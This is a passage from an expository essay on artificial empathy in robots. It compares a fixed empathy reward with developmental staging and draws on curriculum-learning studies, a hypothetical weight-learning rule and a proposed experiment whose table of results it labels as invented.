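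*EMOTE* may solve this problem by translating the other's situation into the agent's own terms. Its example is someone who loves chocolate, dislikes liquorice, and understands another person's pleasure in liquorice by imagining that it is chocolate. A neural network alters the scene just enough that the agent would itself prefer the action the other took. If the robot had often seen the woman hurry to a heater, the network might come to represent the heater as a charger, and the robot could then understand why she needed it. This would work only if the robot had observed her when she was cold and able to move, and had a similar need of its own.

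### Checking the term and choosing the weight

With a fixed empathy reward, the designer can also correct the mistake by hand. She can print the estimated loss for an open window, see that it is 0, and add a term for temperature. She can then copy the correction to every robot, since the method doesn't need a caregiver to raise each one again. She can also set w to 0 to see which behaviour depends on the empathy term. Inspection is harder when a neural network produces the estimate, as in Empathic Deep Q-Learning, because she can read the number but it is hard to find out why it is wrong. She also has to think to check how the robot estimates the effect of cold.

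The weight has to suit the scale of both rewards. If the robot's reward runs from 0 to 100 and the estimate of the woman's welfare from 0 to 1, a robot with a weight of 1 will almost ignore her. Small changes in the weight can also have large effects. In a two-player game where each player gains by betraying the other, *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* found that cooperation was rare at low weights and rose sharply around a threshold. By contrast, Tong and colleagues varied the weights on their two added terms from 1 to 20 and saw little difference in most layouts, though at 1 the agent smashed empty vats to take a shortcut.

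A weight that works in a few trials may still fail later. Mohamed and his co-authors tuned the weights separately for each game and group size. In Commons Harvest, a game where agents can fire a beam that takes 50 points from its target, benevolent agents with estimated rewards averaged −1,604 points per group in eight new runs, while selfish ones averaged 211. The results varied widely, and a few disastrous runs may account for the low average, but a designer would still want to avoid such runs.

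In their 2022 method, Senadeera and colleagues let the weight depend on the situation. They set the agent's selfishness to

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−cρ)),

where ρ runs from −1, when an action leaves the other agent much worse off than the learner, to 1, when it leaves the other much better off. The designer chooses c, which sets how sharply selfishness changes. With c = 4, β is 0.02 at one extreme, 0.5 when both are equally well off, and 0.98 at the other extreme. An agent facing a predator therefore does not let itself be eaten because the predator would enjoy the meal.

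This rule and the reward depend on the same estimate of welfare. A robot with a half-empty battery that detected nothing wrong with the freezing woman would estimate that she was better off than it was and become more selfish.

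## What growing in stages could add to a fixed reward

A designer can repair a fixed empathy reward by adding a term for temperature or changing the weight, and neither requires the robot to grow in stages. Any benefit from growing in stages depends on which part of the robot is supposed to develop.

A robot's perception might mature in a certain order. For example, its vision might start out blurred and sharpen as it learns. Its ability to read other people might grow, so that it learns what a frown means from a caregiver instead of from labelled photographs. Or its motive might grow, so that it helps at first only to end its own distress and later because it wants the other person to be better off.

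"Staging" can mean any of these, but only a change of motive is an alternative to a fixed empathy reward. In R(own) + w × Ŵ(other), perception and the reading of others both contribute to the estimate Ŵ. A designer can set the weight w on the first day and still let the robot's eyesight mature and have a caregiver teach it about faces. Yoshida and Man did something close to this in 2025, when their agent learned to interpret its partner's expression while the weight on the partner's hunger stayed at 0.5.

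### Does it help to start small?

In the ablations that favour maturing perception, Nagai's robot learned to match gestures and Horii's network learned to sort expressions of emotion. Neither task involved helping. At most, the results suggest that a robot with maturing senses might estimate another's state more accurately, which would be useful only if the robot already cared. Maturing perception also helped Horii's network only in combination with a signal that the designer had fixed, the value of each touch.

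Much of the wider evidence on whether early limitations help a learner comes from language. Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, trained a small neural network to predict the next word in sentences such as "boys who chase dogs see girls". To predict "see" and not "sees", the network has to remember that the sentence began with "boys". When Elman gave it the whole language at once, it failed. He then divided the training into five phases, from 10,000 simple sentences in the first to 10,000 complex ones in the last, and the network succeeded, averaging 0.852 on a measure where perfect predictions score 1.

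Elman pointed out that children hear complex sentences from the beginning, so in a second experiment he kept the language the same and let the network's memory grow. At first he erased its record of earlier words after every third or fourth word, then after every fourth or fifth, and so on until he stopped erasing it. The first phase now took 12 passes through the data instead of five, but the network did as well in the end. This resembles Nagai's robot, whose surroundings stayed the same while its vision improved. Elman thought that starting small helps only sometimes, since networks learn some problems better from the full data.

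Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, could not confirm Elman's result. They ran 240 trials with a network similar to his and six versions of a similar language. Half the networks began with simple sentences, and the other half trained throughout on a mixture that was 75 percent complex sentences. Every network made 26 passes through sets of 10,000 sentences. Starting simple did not improve results in any of the six languages, and it was a particular hindrance in the one most like Elman's. In that language, the networks that started with the full mixture reduced their average error from 2.6 to 0.024. The comparison leaves out the worst four of every 20 trials for both methods.

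Rohde and Plaut changed some details of Elman's experiment. They started with random connection weights between −1 and 1, whereas Elman's were between −0.001 and 0.001, and they used a different learning rate and measure of error. Elman had also tried several settings, so neither result depends on a single unlucky choice. Still, the need to start small may come from a particular way of training a network rather than from the difficulty of grammar.

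In *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, Rohde and Plaut (1999) reported that simplified input or limited memory became a hindrance as they made the language more like English, with rules about meaning as well as grammar. Their explanation was that networks of this kind pick up simple regularities before complex ones anyway, so a teacher does not have to arrange that order.

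Studies of other kinds of learning have since found similar results. *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot* (2026) describes a robot that learned numbers better from examples in random order than from a curriculum. It mastered 1 to 4 before larger numbers whatever the order of the examples. The fact that children develop in a fixed sequence is therefore weak evidence that a robot's designer needs to impose that sequence.

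A robot may also have to unlearn some of what it learned in an early stage. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) compares how people and small neural networks learn a task that has a rule and some exceptions. Both learned the rule first, then lost some accuracy on it when they later got the exceptions right. A robot that had learned that smiles mean joy might similarly start to misread some joyful smiles once it learned about polite ones.

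In the largest of these studies, *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained over 25,000 models to classify images. They ranked the images by difficulty and grew the training set from the easiest, from the hardest or in random order. With a normal amount of training, none of these orders was significantly better than using all the images from the start. But starting with the easiest helped when they cut training to a twentieth or a hundredth of its normal length, or when some of the labels were wrong.

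A robot's childhood might meet both conditions, because a caregiver has limited time and sometimes misreads the robot's face. It might then be best to start with clear, exaggerated expressions. But a caregiver's mistakes may follow a pattern, and if she keeps mistaking the robot's fear for surprise, an easy start will not correct her. Wu and colleagues did not test images that gradually become sharper, so their results do not count directly against Nagai's method.

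The case for staging is stronger in reinforcement learning, because an agent that never reaches a reward has little to learn from. Suppose a rescue takes ten correct moves in a row. A beginner that picks each move at random from four options will succeed about once in a million attempts. If it instead practises from one move away from success, then two, and so on up to ten, and remembers what it has learned, it needs about four attempts at each distance, or about 40 in all.

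Psychologists call this kind of training shaping. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), it lets people and animals learn things they could not discover by trial and error, but AI researchers have made little use of curricula because good ones are hard to find. Interest in curricula has grown since programs did well by playing against themselves. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes a curriculum for small language models that, in theory, can need fewer examples than direct training on difficult tasks. In the rescue example, the reward for saving someone never changes, so a designer who had written that reward into the robot could use the same curriculum.

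### Learning from a person or from labels

A robot taught by a caregiver may learn in much the same way as one taught from labelled photographs. Each face the first robot sees is an example, and the robot's internal state is the label. If an engineer recorded these pairs and used them in the same order to train an identical robot, that robot would learn the same associations without meeting anyone. Any advantage of having a caregiver must therefore come from the examples she provides.

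Labelled collections can include thousands of people, which should help a robot with strangers, and a designer can check the labels before using them. But a robot should learn about its caregiver better from her than from a collection. She might go still when she is upset, for example, which is rare in such collections.

A robot could use both. Suppose 20 percent of distressed people in a set of labelled videos go still, and the robot gives this figure the weight of ten observations. It then sees its partner distressed 20 times, and she goes still in 16 of them. Its estimate for her becomes

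(2 + 16) / (10 + 20) = 60 percent.

A robot that had never seen the videos would estimate 80 percent from the same 20 episodes. That estimate may be more accurate for her, but the robot would have had no basis for an estimate when they met, and it might predict that the next stranger will behave as she does.

This calculation assumes that the robot can tell when its partner is distressed, which it doesn't learn from mirroring. When a caregiver copies the robot's unhappy face, the robot sees how she looks when she is copying. If she goes still when she is unhappy herself, the robot may never learn this from the game. It would need other evidence, such as what she says afterwards or whether she starts moving again when comforted. The mirroring experiments therefore support adaptation to a partner less strongly than they first appear to.

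Developmental stages better support grounding, the idea that a robot should understand people's states through its own. In a labelled collection of faces, "sad" is only a category name until someone connects it to the robot's behaviour. If a robot has learned to link sad faces to its own distress, seeing one can immediately affect everything that distress affects. But a designer could connect the label "sad" to the same distress variable by hand, and the two robots would then react alike.

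Perhaps only the robot with a caregiver would understand sadness. Lim and Yalçin compare this question to John Searle's Chinese Room argument, in which someone gives sensible answers in Chinese by following rules for arranging the characters, without understanding the language. A robot might likewise respond well to sadness without feeling anything. But Searle's argument applies equally to both robots, because both run programs, even if one learned part of its program from a person.

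### Can relief turn into concern?

If a robot's motive grew, the robot would eventually help even when it could get the same relief more easily by leaving, and even though nobody had changed its reward. None of the robots and simulations described so far did this.

Some of these models had motives that changed in other ways. But Ogino's cartoon baby still sought closeness for itself, the drifting mood in Hieida's model was always the agent's own, and Zhao's rescuer would be less inclined to help if it got used to another's distress.

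Asada thinks sympathy requires emotional control, but this control would make a robot less helpful if it helps only to feel better. In the earlier example, the robot's distress rises to 5 when a child cries, and comforting her takes 2 units of effort. If the robot learns to hold its distress down to 1, the relief it gets from helping is smaller than the effort required.

Children may not have this problem if, as Davidov and her colleagues thought, they already have some concern for others, which their own distress can crowd out. A robot would have to be given that concern or develop it.

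In 2015, Asada observed that researchers had tried to define intrinsic motivation mathematically but had paid little attention to how it develops. He thought some form of it might be a way to develop artificial empathy, but left open whether it would be explicit or implicit. An explicit motive could be much like a fixed empathy reward, while an implicit one would have to develop from the robot's existing motivations.

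He also noted that WAMOEBA, which tried to keep its bodily condition stable, would do best to sleep unless something disturbed it. A robot whose only goal is relief from other people's distress could similarly achieve it by avoiding people.

Habit could make such a robot look concerned for a while. Suppose it has learned that comforting a child is worth 3, which is 5 units of relief minus 2 of effort. Researchers then switch off its emotional contagion, so that helping costs 2 and brings no relief. If each new experience moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards −2, the estimate after n more episodes is

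−2 + 5 × 0.9ⁿ.

The robot keeps helping as long as this is above 0, which is the value of doing nothing. It falls from 0.15 after eight episodes to −0.06 after nine, so the robot then stops. Anyone who stopped testing after five episodes would have seen it still helping and mistaken a habit for concern.

In theory, a learner that maximises a fixed reward will leave whenever leaving brings more reward. Its motives can therefore change lastingly only if training produces something other than what the reward favours, or if the reward itself changes with experience.

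A hypothetical rule shows how the reward could change. Suppose the weight w on the child's welfare starts at 0 and changes after each episode by

Δw = 0.002 × (change in the robot's comfort) × (change in the child's welfare).

At first the robot is in a room with no exit, where its distress ends only when the child recovers. Each time it comforts her, its comfort rises by 5 and her welfare by 3, so w rises by 0.03. After 12 episodes, w is 0.36 and someone opens the door. Leaving takes 1 unit of effort and is worth 4, while helping is worth 3 + 3w, or 4.08, so the robot stays. If the door had been open from the start, the robot would have left every time, the child's welfare would not have changed, and w would have stayed at 0.

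The order of the robot's experiences matters here, as a defender of staging would expect. But the designer wrote the rule and could have set the weight w to 0.36 on the first day. The upbringing makes the weight depend on the robot's history with a particular person, which is useful only if that history is a good guide to how much that person should matter.

If the robot and the child had competed for something they both needed, its comfort might have risen by 5 each time her welfare fell by 3. After 12 episodes, w would be −0.36, and her misfortunes would please it. The robot would have learned schadenfreude, which is among the final points of Asada's sequence, by the same rule through which it learned concern. An engineer who wants a kind robot would have to stop the sequence early or make sure the robot never learned to treat anyone as a rival.

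### Who raises the robot, and who can correct it?

A robot raised by a caregiver depends on that person, who may be inattentive, unusual or cruel. The designer of a fixed reward may be no wiser, but other people can read the reward term she wrote and object to it. To find out what a caregiver has taught a robot, they would have to test the robot in many situations, and again after each attempt to correct it.

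Asada proposed imitating the roles of oxytocin and dopamine in the brain to raise or lower a model's emotional sensitivity and cognitive ability. He wanted to use this to study disorders of empathy, but it would also let the designer of a household robot regain some control.

Raising robots would also be expensive. If each robot needed 200 hours with a caregiver, a thousand would need 200,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for 100 people. A company would be tempted to raise one robot well and copy it.

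Copying would weaken two of the main arguments for an upbringing, because the copies would not have adapted to the people they were going to live with and would have no personal history to make their empathy more authentic. Lim and Yalçin allow that a robot's experience might be part of one that many robots share, so they might accept the copies. But if a robot can count another robot's recorded experience as its own, it is hard to say why recordings of human experience should not count too. A language model trained on people's accounts of grief might then have a claim to authenticity without having had a caregiver.

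A family might still prefer a robot that had learned from them, and after a year that robot might understand them better than any copy could. This is a good reason to let a robot keep learning about people at home, but a weaker reason to let it learn there whether those people matter.

### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could compare four simulated robots with the same body and the same capacity to catch distress from others. Two would have a fixed empathy reward and two would not. In each pair, one robot would acquire its abilities in stages, starting with blurred senses and simple exchanges with a caregiver, and the other would have all its abilities from the start.

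All four would need the same number of episodes, with the same partners and situations, since otherwise a robot might do better only because it had seen more. The robots without stages should have both a blurred and a sharp view, in case blurring helps even when it doesn't come first. Another group could gain the same abilities one at a time in random order. Wu and colleagues used a similar control to separate the effect of order from the effect of a gradually growing training set.

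In the first test, the robots would meet people who showed distress in unfamiliar ways, such as going still. In the second, they would meet people whose needs differed from their own, such as someone who suffered from cold when cold had never troubled the robots. In the third, each robot could end its own distress by leaving, as in Batson's experiment. The fixed empathy reward would have to keep counting the person's last known state after a robot left, and the robots would have to keep learning long enough for a habit to fade.

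The table gives invented results for the test with an easy escape, as the percentage of trials in which the robot stays and helps.

| Robot | If only the fixed reward matters | If staging improves the reading of others | If staging changes the motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stages, no empathy reward | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Stages, no empathy reward | 5 | 5 | 60 |
| No stages, fixed empathy reward | 70 | 70 | 70 |
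| Stages and fixed empathy reward | 70 | 90 | 90 |

The robot with stages and no empathy reward is the most informative. If it stayed to help, researchers would have evidence that a motive can develop beyond seeking relief, and they could find out how by removing parts of the robot one at a time, as Spisak and colleagues did with their simulated infant. If it left, but stages helped the robot with the empathy reward, a designer would have reason to use both stages and the reward. If stages made no difference in any test, the designer could leave them out, although researchers might still want the staged robot as a model of how children develop.

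Elman's disagreement with Rohde and Plaut suggests that training settings that suit one method can make another look ineffective. The researchers should therefore put equal effort into tuning each robot and repeat the comparison with many random starts. They should also try several weights for the empathy reward, because a staged robot could easily beat a fixed-reward robot whose empathy reward was weighted too low to matter.
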